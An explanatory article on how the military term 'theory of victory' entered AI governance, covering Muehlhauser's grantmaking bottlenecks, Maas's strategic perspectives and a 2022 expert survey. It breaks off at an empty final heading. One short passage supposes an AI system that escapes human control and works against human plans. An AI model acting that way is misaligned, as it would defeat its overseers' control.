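# How AI governance research adopted the term "theory of victory"

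## The military term and the planning problem in AI governance

In military writing, a theory of victory is an account of what winning would consist of and how one side's actions would bring it about. From about 2022, people working on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the term for complete accounts of how humanity might safely get through the arrival of very powerful AI systems. They had plenty of things to do but no agreed reason to think that doing them would achieve their goal, a planning problem that a military strategist would have recognised.

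### The term in military writing

American war colleges teach students to break a strategy into ends (the outcome a state wants), ways (the course of action it will take) and means (the tools it will use). A plan can specify all three without explaining why the action should produce the outcome. A theory of victory defines success and explains why certain actions will produce it. Planners tend to leave out that explanation.

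The strategist Colin Gray complained in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979) that the United States had no picture of how a nuclear war might end on acceptable terms, and so no basis for choosing its weapons or planning their use. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official for nuclear policy, defined a theory of victory in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) as "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". The political scientist Eliot Cohen made it one component of strategy, alongside priorities and sequencing, and glossed it in *Obama's COIN Toss* (2009) as "we will succeed for the following reasons". When Kevin Benson, a retired US Army colonel, wrote to ask what he meant by the term, Cohen replied "why do we think this will work?", which Benson later printed in an article for the Modern War Institute.

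Cohen was writing in 2009 about Afghanistan. On 1 December of that year President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops there and start bringing them home after 18 months. He named three objectives: to deny the terrorist group al-Qaeda a safe haven, to reverse the momentum of the Taliban insurgency, and to strengthen the Afghan government and its forces. Cohen thought the campaign lacked an argument that its means would achieve these aims. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, argued that this gap arose because commanders had worked out how extra troops would help protect the Afghan population from insurgents, but not how protecting the population would serve American political objectives. He pointed out that al-Qaeda was by then mostly in Pakistan. The administration did have an implicit account of how the campaign would succeed,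 in which American troops would clear territory, hold it and hand it over. For that to work, the war had to turn against the Taliban by July 2011, and the Afghan army had to be able to start taking over by then. Warden gave reasons to doubt both.

Some defence planners regard the term as redundant, since any good strategy should already contain a theory of how to win. Roberts replied that this theory is often only implied, and that it cannot be tested until it is written down. When examined, it may turn out to be a slogan or a hope about how the adversary will behave. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, agreed that the causal logic should be explicit but preferred "theory of success" for national strategy, which seldom aims to defeat anyone. By that reasoning, "success" would suit AI governance better too, since the field has no enemy army and "victory"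 there has to mean something like a good outcome for everybody.

### AI governance and its vocabulary

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions, inside and outside government, that influence how the development and use of AI affect society. Examples include export controls on computer chips and a company's internal rules for deciding when a system is safe to release. AI alignment is the related technical problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers want, even when those systems are far more capable than their designers.

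A good deal of AI governance concerns systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants. The people who borrowed the military term were thinking about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They worried mainly about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war or a pandemic could kill a very large number of people without being an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if almost everyone survived it.

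Many of these people were also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because today's choices could affect a great many people in later generations. On that view, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can matter more than a large and certain benefit to people alive now. People who aren't longtermists can also fear an AI catastrophe, if only because they want their children to survive, but longtermism shaped how the field's main funders judged their work. It led them to evaluate policies by their eventual effects, which are hard to observe and slow to appear.

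People in AI governance use the term "intermediate goals" for aims that are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than "pay for this fellowship". Examples include slowing AI progress and making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe. "Strategic clarity" means knowing which of these goals are worth pursuing, based on a grounded model of the problem.

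### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had funded work in the area since about 2015 but could not find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. Muehlhauser attributed this to three bottlenecks in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), a post that gave his own views and not necessarily his employer's.

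One was the shortage of people who were sympathetic to longtermism and had the interests, skills and experience to work on AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. He based this on an estimate of about 6,500 active members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents ranked the long-term future as their top cause. For comparison, he cited some 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Most of his grants had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard of the idea.

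Muehlhauser could have funded such people without much difficulty if he had known what to fund them to do. But the field lacked the strategic clarity and forecasting ability to tell which intermediate goals offered a high return, or were even net positive. This second bottleneck matters most for the later history of the term. Muehlhauser had already described it to a general audience in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, where he called it "sign uncertainty". By this he meant doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for society in the long run, on top of the ordinary doubt about whether anyone could achieve it. His example was faster economic growth, which might help countries manage transformative AI by making politics less of a fight over fixed shares. But it might also leave less time to develop and test the technical and governance solutions needed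 to manage it.

Doubt about whether a goal would help or harm lowers the expected value of pursuing it. Suppose, for illustration, that achieving a goal would produce 100 units of benefit if it helps and 100 units of damage if it harms. A funder certain it would help expects a benefit of 100. A funder who thinks it 60 per cent likely to help expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. At even odds the expected value is zero, however skilled the people pursuing the goal may be. Open Philanthropy recommended only grants above a threshold of expected benefit per dollar, so this doubt alone could rule out a goal, and Open Philanthropy reported that it ruled out many.

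The obvious remedy was to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, but a third bottleneck made this difficult. Few longtermists were available to do the research, and Muehlhauser and his colleagues struggled to define projects that would answer longtermists' questions if other researchers did the work. In a minority of cases, the research risked spreading dangerous information. More often, the difficulty was that researchers approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they have in mind. For example, a scholar of arms control might do excellent work on which agreements reduce tension over a decade without establishing whether those agreements make an irreversible catastrophe less likely.

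The three problems made one another worse. Clearer goals would have eased the shortage of people, because the funder could have backed anyone effective at pursuing a good goal, whatever that person believed about the far future. But clarifying the goals required the same scarce people, or research that outsiders could not easily take over.

Muehlhauser based his evidence for the lack of clarity on hundreds of hours spent over several years discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He reported very little consensus on which goals were net positive. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk from AI, whether anyone could robustly align a broadly superhuman system with human values if it were built with roughly the methods then in use, and how AI was most likely to lead to an existential catastrophe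 or to an extraordinarily good future. Muehlhauser thought there might be even less agreement on such questions than a few years earlier, though he allowed that this could be partly because the field now had more veterans and hence more views.

This is one well-placed person's account, not a survey, and it does not record who held which view or how strongly. Still, Muehlhauser had good reason to look for agreement, since each goal he could defend would have given him something to fund. He also distinguished disagreement from ignorance. Open Philanthropy could commit large sums to a goal without expert agreement if its own view was clear enough. He took the lack of consensus as a sign that the fundamental questions were hard to settle with any evidence then available. Some of that difficulty was to be expected in a problem that requires forecasts decades ahead, which perhaps nobody can make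 well. But he thought agreement had been harder to reach in AI governance than in work on pandemics and biological weapons, where Open Philanthropy had the same longtermist motives. If he was right, the long time horizon cannot fully explain the difficulty.

The field did have some agreed aims. Open Philanthropy had settled on a few intermediate goals that it considered clearly worth pursuing, including particular lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to make complex AI systems safe and secure. Most of its remaining money went to research that might identify further goals, to building the field through scholarships and professional networks, and to training and advice for people who might later have influence. Most of these grants could prove useful under several accounts of how the future would go, which is sensible when a funder does not know which account is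 correct.

He gave individuals similar advice, suggesting that they give extra weight to learning about themselves, developing skills and building credibility, so that they could act once the right course became clearer. He had in mind a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that most affected how transformative AI turned out. If one came before 2100, he guessed it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. Many of the decisions would fall to technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and to the leading AI companies.

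He was cautious about strategic research. Several people, including him, had tried for years to produce more clarity, and he was not sure the field had much more of it than when they started. He thought some work had helped a little, such as forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive and studies of the computer chip supply chain. None of it made clear which goals were robustly good, partly because this depended on many factors and researchers had examined only a few of them in depth. He advised that anyone who wanted to try should usually first study widely, talk at length with the field's veterans, and work in a relevant part of government or a leading AI laboratory.

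The shortage of people has changed since then. GovAI, a research organisation that trains newcomers to AI governance, took a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025, and its alumni that year went on to places such as Google DeepMind and the US Senate. Money is more plentiful too. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and most of that money is held up because very few advisers can find and vet projects. More staff would help with vetting, but hiring them would not by itself settle whether a well-run project serves a goal that makes the world safer.

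Muehlhauser's 2021 post describes a gap similar to the one that Cohen and Warden saw in the Afghan surge, though it never uses the phrase "theory of victory". In both cases there were resources and a broad aim, but little explanation of how the resources would achieve the aim. The AI case was harder because the grantmakers weren't sure whether some of their options would help or harm. For example, a planner who expects safety to come from slow technical and regulatory work will count faster economic growth as a harm, while one who expects it to come from friendlier relations between states may count it as a help. Neither can judge whether growth is a good goal without first saying how things are supposed to go well. Writing that explanation down would at least let other people examine it, though they might find that it depended on the same forecasts that nobody knew how to make.

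## Who brought the term into AI governance and how they defined it

No single person introduced "theory of victory" to AI governance. By the end of 2022, several people were using the phrase, many of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss their work. They all used it to talk about success, but they differed over which outcomes it covered and how much of the path to those outcomes it had to describe.

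### First uses

Before people working on AI commonly used the phrase, a forum member who posts as Linch asked what theory of victory lay behind the movement's work on farmed animals. Linch saw a lot of activity but no clearly explained path from it to a goal, and suggested that victory could mean either that factory farming ends completely or that advocates make so much progress that nearly all of them would willingly leave for another cause. The second could happen while some factory farms were still operating, if other problems had come to look more urgent.

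Linch sketched four routes. In one, meat substitutes become cheap and good while public disapproval of factory farming grows, and one country after another bans it. In another, substitutes stay expensive, but people become rich enough and concerned enough about animals to pay for them anyway. In a third, which involves transformative AI, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI laboratories care about animal welfare, so any plan they make for a future with safe AI excludes large-scale animal suffering. Linch described the step from their concern to that future as "magic happens".

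Linch called these toy models, too sketchy to count as real theories of victory but already so detailed that Linch didn't much believe any of them. Any such story about AI has the same problem, because each added step makes it more useful to a planner but less likely to come true as written. A story with five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of coming true. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

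The earliest dated definition in AI governance appears to be Sam Clarke's, from 18 January 2022. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* described the field for newcomers and sorted its work by how close it was to practice. Strategy research looked for good high-level goals, and tactics research looked for plans to achieve them. Other people turned the results into specific policies, argued for those policies or carried them out. A theory of victory falls under both strategy and tactics, since it joins a goal to a way of reaching it. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis credited Clarke's overview with one of two existing definitions of the term. It credited the other to Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, sent to specialists in October and November 2022.

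Others soon used the term too, and Clarke may not have been the first. Muehlhauser did not use it in his 2021 account of the field's problems, but in a 2022 forum comment he explained what he meant by it, as though he had been using it for some time. Another forum member asked, in *Where are the long termist theories of victory impact*, whether longtermists had such theories and were keeping them in private documents. That writer used "victory" and "impact" interchangeably, and wanted theories both for particular causes, such as eliminating the risk from AI, and for longtermism as a whole.

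How the phrase passed from military writing to the forum is unclear. Linch used it without mentioning Gray, Cohen or any other strategist. Writers in the field had been more careful with another term borrowed from the military, "defence in depth", which means protecting something with several imperfect layers of safeguards. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser traced that idea from military strategy through nuclear reactors, aviation and surgery before applying it to AI companies. "Theory of victory" was introduced without a comparable history, so forum members were free to interpret it themselves.

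### Best outcomes and successful outcomes

In 2022, one writer who was new to the concept publicly explained how they understood it and invited corrections. They took a theory of victory to be a specific vision of the actions and events in a winning scenario. To find that scenario, a planner would imagine that a problem had turned out as well as it does in the best 5 per cent, or the best 1 per cent, of possible futures, and ask what must have happened along the way. The planner would answer by backchaining, which means starting from the goal and working out each preceding step until they reach the present.

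Charities already used backchaining to write a "theory of change", an account of how their activities will bring about the change they want. The forum writer thought a theory of victory differed mainly in focusing on the best cases. A theory of victory also assumed that people would act when they had most influence, since otherwise the outcome would not be among the best.

The writer applied the definition to climate change. In the resulting scenario, research improves solar power, batteries and nuclear fusion, regulators make it easier to build large clean-energy projects, and rich countries export the technology. Energy becomes so abundant that fossil fuels lose their market and capturing carbon from the air becomes affordable. Warming stays below 2°C, and temperatures eventually fall back towards their pre-industrial level.

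A similar story about AI was much harder to write. The writer observed that better batteries are plainly good for the climate, whereas people in AI disagreed about whether almost any action would help or harm. Muehlhauser had given the same reason for turning down grants. Backchaining can't remove this doubt, because someone working backwards from a good outcome still has to know which earlier events would make it more likely.

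Muehlhauser replied that he used the term for outcomes that counted as success, not for those above the 95th percentile. Successful outcomes might make up the top 5 per cent of possibilities or the top 20. He thought success was less likely with AI than with climate change, so his theory of victory for AI would include less likely outcomes.

Suppose, for example, that someone ranks every way the arrival of transformative AI could go, from best to worst, and judges that there is a 20 per cent chance of an outcome good enough to count as success. The top 5 per cent of outcomes is then only the best quarter of the successful ones (5 ÷ 20). A theory built on the best-case definition would leave out the other three-quarters, in which humanity also succeeds, but less well.

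That could lead to a bad plan. For example, AI alignment might turn out to be easy in the best quarter of successes, while in the rest it is hard and governments slow development long enough for researchers to solve it. A planner who studies only the best cases would focus on what to do if alignment is easy and might neglect governments, even though three-quarters of the chance of success depends on them.

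If success is less likely than the cut-off, the definition fails in the opposite way. With a 2 per cent chance of success, the top 5 per cent of outcomes consists of two percentage points of success and three of the least bad failures, so most of what the planner would call victory is failure.

Muehlhauser's version avoids both errors, but only if people can decide how good an outcome must be to count as success. The percentile version lets them postpone that decision, since they can rank outcomes without agreeing on which are good enough. This may be its only advantage in a field whose members disagreed about so much else. The forum writer accepted the correction and revised the definition to cover whatever share of futures it took to achieve victory, but kept the passage that described the focus on best cases as the main difference between a theory of victory and a theory of change.

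Other replies stretched the term further, until it could refer to almost any hopeful plan. One person gave a theory of victory that began with forming an independent view of AI alignment and ended with alignment as a large field of theoretical computer science, with many of its members trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. Such a field would be a useful intermediate goal, but it could exist and still fail to prevent one. Another person described how charities in the movement might come to have excellent software, if programmers learned their trade in well-paid jobs and the charities treated them well when they applied.

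### Maas's strategic perspectives

In July 2022, Matthijs Maas gave the term a more specific role. Maas, a researcher at the Legal Priorities Project with a background in governance and international law, had spent more than two years talking with people in the field about their disagreements. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas 2022) began a series meant to lay out 15 views of what the field should do.

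Maas called each view a strategic perspective and gave it four parts. The first was a set of assumptions about the problem, including how AI would develop and what governments could do about it. The second was what he called a loose theory of victory or impact story, which described what solving the problem would look like. The third was a set of historical analogies used for guidance or inspiration, and the fourth was a set of intermediate goals that led to actions people could take soon.

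Maas summed up each perspective in a slogan, though he admitted the slogans were oversimplified. "Partisans" would choose one developer of advanced AI and help it win the race safely or in the service of good values. "Coalitional" thinkers would create a joint programme to avoid a race and share the benefits. "Containing" meant coordinating to delay the most powerful systems or stop anyone from ever building them. Under "pivotal engineering", researchers would have one chance to align the first human-level general AI, and someone would then take a decisive step, known as a pivotal act, to deal with any unsafe systems.

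Some of the 15 perspectives hardly contained a theory of victory. The "exploratory" perspective recommended research until the field knew enough to act safely, but didn't describe how the problem would end. The "sceptical" perspective recommended waiting, on the grounds that transformative AI was impossible, that its long-term effects shouldn't take ethical priority, or that nobody could reliably shape them.

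The second post in the series explained the purpose of such a map by distinguishing three things the field might lack. Maas's version of strategic clarity required a detailed account of the technical and political landscape and a clear route from that account to near-term action. Strategic consensus meant that nearly everyone shared the same account. Strategic coherence meant only that different groups did not catastrophically interfere with or erode one another's efforts.

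A group that supports a national champion and a group that wants a joint international programme can each have a clear plan, but they have no consensus. Whether they have coherence depends on how their actions affect each other. If support for the champion frightens other countries out of the joint programme, the two groups have lost coherence despite their clear plans.

Muehlhauser, writing about clarity and consensus in 2021, thought they were probably correlated. Maas doubted that the field needed full consensus. He thought it might do as well or better with a portfolio of different views, as long as each was clear and the groups avoided undermining one another. But he thought the field needed at least one account clear enough to guide action, which had to combine knowledge of the strategic parameters, a list of the available options, and a theory of impact or victory for choosing among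 them. He thought researchers had contributed to all three but had not persuaded a large part of the field.

In the comments, one reader agreed with ten of the perspectives and thought people should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arose. Maas conceded that the word "perspective" suggested too strongly that everyone had to pick one, and that a mixture was probably best while so much remained uncertain. But he said some perspectives would still conflict. For example, people who wanted policies designed for future AI would talk openly to officials about human-level general AI, while some of those who wanted to build influence, or to set precedents through rules for existing systems, would rather not raise it.

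Another reader suggested assigning a probability to each perspective and dividing resources accordingly. The first reader asked what the probabilities would refer to. A person can estimate the chance that alignment is easy, or that a joint programme would succeed if governments tried it. But a perspective combines factual assumptions with goals and recommendations, and a recommendation doesn't have a probability of being true.

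Maas's own tentative preferences suggest a way to avoid this problem, because he applied probabilities to facts about the world and chose a perspective based on them. He favoured a mixture of approaches by default. If transformative AI was coming extremely soon and the chances of aligning it were reasonably good, he would switch to pivotal engineering and to policies written specifically for future systems. If alignment was very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containing.

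The series stopped after its second post, although Maas told a reader that he planned to continue it in a long report. The 15 theories of victory he had promised therefore appeared on the forum only as slogans, without the full argument for how each would lead to success.

### "Complete stories"

On 28 November 2023, Maas announced three reviews of the field's research and vocabulary. One of them, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, along with five terms for how immediate actions connect to eventual goals. It defined theories of victory as "complete stories" of how humanity successfully gets through the transition to a world with advanced AI.

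Maas credited this definition to an earlier source, most probably Clarke's overview. Convergence Analysis also cited Clarke for a definition of the term, and Maas's review repeats Clarke's definition of longtermist AI governance word for word. If Clarke's overview is the source, the definition that a 2023 reference work presented to lawyers and policymakers comes from an introductory forum post from January 2022.

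In the review, Maas also reworked the strategic perspective as a "strategic approach". He kept its four parts but changed "a loose theory of victory or impact story" to "a broad theory of victory and impact story". He did not explain the change from "or" to "and", or how a theory of victory differed from an impact story. He was mapping the field's language and chose not to judge which terms were sound, though he remarked that the field tended to produce concepts with competing definitions.

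### How the definitions differ

These definitions determine what a planner must include and what they can leave out. The table compares them with the military sense on four points.

| Definition | End state | Causal path | Probability | Named actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Yes, success in a conflict | Yes, reasons why the actions will work | No figure, but the path must be plausible | Yes, one side and its enemy |
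| Best-case | Yes, the best few per cent of outcomes | Yes, actions and events | Yes, as a cut-off | No |
| Muehlhauser's | Yes, any outcome that counts as success | Implied | No fixed level | No |
| Part of a strategic perspective | Yes, what solving the problem looks like | Loose | No | No |
| "Complete stories" | Yes, a successful transition | Yes, and complete | No | Only humanity as a whole |

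All five call for an end state, but the ones from AI governance leave its content almost entirely open. In his 2023 review, Maas described a "beneficial" AI outcome as one that is desired, or at least not catastrophic, and called the idea undertheorised. People might settle what counts as beneficial by appealing to a moral philosophy, by formally combining everyone's preferences, or through a legitimate process such as a democratic one. Until they do, two planners can each give a complete account of a successful transition while aiming at different outcomes. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* narrowed the end state to one in which humanity averts an existential catastrophe. Later in 2024, Katzke and Bullock, in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, asked for a state in which the risk stays negligible.

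The "complete stories" wording sets the strictest requirement for a causal path, and it comes closest to what Cohen wanted from the planners of the Afghan surge. Maas's 2022 version requires less because it puts near-term actions in a separate part of the perspective, so a writer could meet it by describing a solved problem and listing some useful projects without showing that the projects would solve it.

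The most serious omission is how likely a plan is to work. The best-case definition uses probability only to select outcomes, so it doesn't help a writer judge a given plan's chances. A funder choosing between two complete stories needs to know how likely each is and how much a grant would change the odds. No single story has to be probable, since many different paths could end well. But if a definition emphasises completeness and doesn't require an estimate of probability, people who use it may favour a vivid story over a likely one.

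### The missing opponent

Unlike Roberts's definition of the military term, none of the AI definitions mentions an enemy. That suits a field with no army to defeat, but it removes a useful test, which Warden applied to the Afghan surge. A military planner has to explain why the enemy will give up or become unable to fight on, and expect the enemy to adapt.

Plans for AI governance also meet resistance. Under the containing perspective, companies that expect large profits from advanced AI and governments that expect a military advantage have reason to keep developing it, and might do so in secret. If humanity is the story's only character, a writer can describe a worldwide halt without explaining who persuaded or stopped these companies and governments. The partisan perspective does imply rivals, who may speed up when they see the champion getting help, leaving everyone less time to make the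 technology safe.

An AI system that had escaped human control would be the closest thing to a military enemy, since it might anticipate a plan and work against it. But planners can't study it the way a general studies an opposing army, because it may not exist yet, and in many of their scenarios for success it never exists.

The meaning of "we" also changed when AI governance borrowed the term. In Cohen's definition, "we" meant a government that could send troops. Forum writers said "we" too, but they could advise but not command the governments and companies that would make the main decisions. Clarke guessed in 2022 that only about 60 people were working on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects.

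Maas's 2023 review contains the vocabulary for filling this gap, in an appendix separate from the definition of a theory of victory. A "key actor" is one whose decisions will strongly affect the outcome, a "lever" is a tool that actor can use, and a "pathway" is a means by which other people can influence the actor's choice. A story in those terms might name the United States government as the key actor and export controls on chips as the lever. Anyone telling it would then have to explain how a few dozen researchers could persuade officials to use the controls, and how China would respond.

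## How forum writers and funders used the term to question strategy

However they defined victory, people soon used the term to demand that others explain how their work would lead to success or admit that they couldn't. One forum member demanded this of longtermists in general. Rethink Priorities then asked the same of more than two hundred people who knew AI governance, on behalf of a funder that needed to decide what to pay for.

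### The forum question

In *Where are the long termist theories of victory impact*, a forum member wanted longtermists to do more than believe that the long-run future matters and that people can probably affect it. The member wanted them to explain how they would affect it and how they would know if they were failing, so that they could move their effort elsewhere. If such plans existed in private Google Docs, the member wanted to know why they hadn't been made public.

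The argument was mainly about accountability. A charity that treats a disease today produces results within its staff's careers, so other people can check them and stop funding what doesn't work. A longtermist can promise results that nobody now alive will see, and the forum member admitted to feeling this temptation. The member also thought that longtermists, who were asking people to change careers and give money, owed those people some way of judging when to change their minds. The member was undecided about longtermism, and also complained that many global health programmes had effects that faded too soon.

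They suggested starting with a theory of victory for one to three specific measures against pandemics and building from there. They also listed existing work, including write-ups on farmed animals, institutional decision-making and AI governance, though they thought the AI governance ones were mostly about finding proof of impact in the fairly near term.

The replies did not settle the matter. One person pointed back to the AI governance write-ups, since longtermists consider that cause pressing. The same person was also curious about the private documents, but had seen only whiteboard drawings at conferences and perhaps a few written ideas. If that experience was typical, many of the missing theories had not been written down, even privately.

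This person also thought the worry about accountability was overstated, because the stakes differ so much between causes. Even if biased reasoning had inflated the estimated benefit of work on AI tenfold, so that it would reduce existential risk by 0.0001 per cent rather than 0.001 per cent, it would probably still beat work on asteroids, which pose a far smaller risk. The forum member answered that approaches to the same problem also vary greatly in plausibility.

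That answer shows that the defence is incomplete, because high stakes may justify choosing AI as a cause but don't help anyone choose between a treaty and a training programme. A tenfold exaggeration is also a mild error in a field where people disagree about whether many actions help or harm, since higher stakes increase the damage from a project that makes catastrophe more likely.

*Visionary pragmatism*, a forum post, makes the same complaint about the animal advocacy movement. It assumes that most campaigners have some model of how their work leads to their final goal. But they seldom publish it, so others can't examine it or coordinate around it.

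### The Rethink Priorities survey

To ease the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described, Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities to survey other people in the field. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) replied.

Each respondent had to give a theory of victory for AI risk. Rethink Priorities defined this as the main high-level plan the respondent would propose for how humanity could plausibly manage the development and deployment of transformative AI and achieve lasting good outcomes. This was stricter than most definitions at the time because respondents had to propose a plausible plan of their own, not just describe a good future. But they didn't have to say how likely the plan was to work, and it was still a plan for humanity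 as a whole to carry out.

Respondents also rated 53 intermediate goals as uses of a funder's money, suggested others, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and said when they expected transformative AI. Rethink Priorities hoped the results would help funders, policymakers, researchers, staff at AI companies and newcomers discover options they hadn't considered, or decide how much weight to give each theory and goal. The results could also show which questions most needed further research.

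The think tank asked readers of the survey results to follow a policy on sharing them. But Michael Aird, who helped run the survey and co-led the think tank's AI governance team, discussed the findings at length on a podcast in spring 2023. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, he said respondents had imagined Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years, then rated how worried or excited they would be on a scale from −3 to +3.

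That wording limits what a high score means. A respondent who gave a goal +3 was approving of at least $25 million being spent on it by a funder they probably considered careful. They might still have been alarmed to see someone else pursue the same goal. Aird thought many respondents believed other people could do a lot of harm that way.

Respondents' favorite goals included securing and monitoring the world's largest clusters of AI chips, and persuading staff at leading AI companies in democracies that very advanced AI poses massive threats. They also liked government spending on security features in AI chips, better coordination between the leading companies, and anything that made war between great powers less likely. They disliked increasing government spending on general AI research, as Rethink Priorities had expected. Other people were already pursuing some goals that Rethink Priorities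 thought were bad, and it had included those goals so it could show those people what the field thought.

Opinions varied a good deal. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale, roughly the gap between feeling neutral about a goal and being a little excited by it. On average, respondents put their likelihood of changing their answers after more research or debate near the middle. Aird still thought some goals had enough support for people to start on them after checking their plans with others. He felt people in the field had spent too long telling themselves that nobody could know what to do.

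### Five candidate plans

Aird described five theories of victory in the Hear This Idea interview. Some had emerged from the survey and others he knew from elsewhere. He said many people seemed to favour one or another of them but gave no counts, so his list is evidence of which plans specialists were considering, but not of how many supported each.

| Theory of victory | How it would work | Difficulty Aird raised |
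|---|---|---|
| International regime | Treaties and monitoring bodies stop unsafe development, as similar institutions have helped limit nuclear weapons | It needs years to set up |
| US-led coalition | The United States and its allies use export controls, secrecy and surveillance to stop unsafe development | AI chips are harder to track than nuclear material because they resemble ordinary computer parts |
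| Responsible companies | Enough leading AI companies put safety first, and their best practices become industry standards and then law | Competition law might treat their cooperation as collusion |
| One company's aligned AI | A company builds a safe system just powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger | The more capable the system, the more dangerous it is if alignment fails |
| Muddling through | Many partial safeguards and adaptable institutions together prove sufficient | Nobody can specify the plan in advance |

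All five would also need a great deal of alignment research. Aird saw them largely as ways to give researchers time to do it and to make sure developers used the results.

The last entry shows how easily someone could meet the demand for a theory of victory without committing to much. A person who answers that many safeguards will together be enough has named an outcome and a general reason for hope. Unless they also say which safeguards, and which failures each would catch, it is hard to see what evidence could prove them wrong. The approach may still be sensible when nobody can predict how AI will develop, but it is a weak answer to the forum member who wanted to know when longtermists would admit failure.

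When one of the interviewers asked whether the field had a plan, Aird said it did not, but that it had a portfolio of candidates, some more developed than others. He knew of none that people were very confident they could achieve, that would be enough if achieved, and that wouldn't happen without their help. He also said he had been a high-school mathematics teacher about three years earlier and now co-led a team that he thought made up around a tenth of the field. He took this as a sign that the problem was not under control.

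### From theories to actions

Aird wanted researchers to use theories of victory to judge particular projects. They would first divide their attention among the plausible theories, then ask which intermediate goals would help or hinder each theory and which actions would help or hinder each goal. He pictured the result as a diagram with green and red arrows of different thicknesses.

Aird wanted people to give more weight to theories where their own effort would make the most difference, rather than weighting them simply by their chance of success. For example, companies might be likely to regulate themselves even if no one in the field encouraged them, so extra work on that plan would achieve little.

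Aird's examples show how the method can explain a disagreement. Research on tracking AI chips would help both a US-led coalition and an international regime, since each has to know who is training powerful systems. A person undecided between the two plans could therefore support that research with some confidence. Aird thought the October 2022 US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China probably helped the US-led plan, because they kept more of the ability to build advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, but probably hurt the international plan by increasing tension. He thought they might also have given the United States more leverage to bring China into an agreement.

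Suppose two funders agree that the restrictions are worth +10 under the US-led plan and −10 under the international one. A funder who puts 70 per cent of the weight on the US-led plan values them at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or +4. A funder with the opposite weights values them at −4. The two disagree about whether the restrictions are good even though they agree about every effect the restrictions would have. Unless they write down their theories of victory, they may spend their time arguing about the restrictions.

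Aird did not expect anyone to fill in the whole diagram with numbers, and he warned that the numbers wouldn't be very reliable, but he drew practical advice from it. He thought a treaty was less likely to be a major success than an effort led by companies. He still wanted some people to start on a treaty immediately, because governments need longer to negotiate one than companies need to change their practices. If the treaty looked hopeless in four years, they could stop. He also recommended working backwards from disaster, by describing step by step how things could go badly and looking for a step that someone could prevent.

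The survey could not complete this diagram because Rethink Priorities asked people for their theory of victory and their ratings of goals, but not how good each goal would be if a particular theory were right. When two respondents disagreed about a goal, a reader couldn't tell whether they had different plans in mind or disagreed about what the goal would do for the same plan. In the first case, they need to compare their plans, while in the second, they may need only better evidence about the goal. Researchers could have looked for correlations between people's theories and their ratings, but with 107 respondents divided among several theories and 53 goals, many of the groups would have been very small.

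### What the sample can show

The survey covered a large part of a small field. In the Hear This Idea interview, Aird estimated that about 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern for existential risk, and about 300 on technical safety. Some of the people he surveyed had other jobs but knew the subject well. He said respondents each spent several hours on their answers.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the respondents were representative. One thoughtful reply is enough to show that a plan exists or to raise an objection nobody had considered. The spread of scores also clearly showed that informed people disagree.

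The survey is much weaker evidence of how many people in the field held a view. Rethink Priorities chose whom to invite, and 122 of the people it invited did not reply. If 64 of the 107 respondents (60 per cent) approved of a goal, support among all 229 invitees could be anywhere from 28 per cent (64 ÷ 229), if none of the others approved, to 81 per cent (186 ÷ 229), if all of them did. The true figure was probably not near either extreme, but people willing to spend hours on a survey may well differ from those who aren't.

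Agreement among the respondents is not strong evidence that they were right, because they belonged to a small community whose members read one another's work and attended the same events. Aird called the survey semi-expert, "to the extent that we have experts". Rethink Priorities had chosen respondents for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance, so their support for an international regime would be little evidence that officials in Washington or Beijing would join one.

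Timing may also have influenced the answers. Most came in just after the American chip restrictions, and an interviewer asked Aird whether the news had made respondents keener on controlling chips. He doubted it, because specialists at a private conference in September 2022 had already been just as enthusiastic. That makes the restrictions a less likely explanation, but the conference may not be independent evidence, since many of the same people may have attended it and answered the survey. The answers also predated ChatGPT, which brought AI risk to wide public attention. By 2023, Aird expected that respondents would have been more willing to raise the subject with governments and companies.

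### How the results circulated

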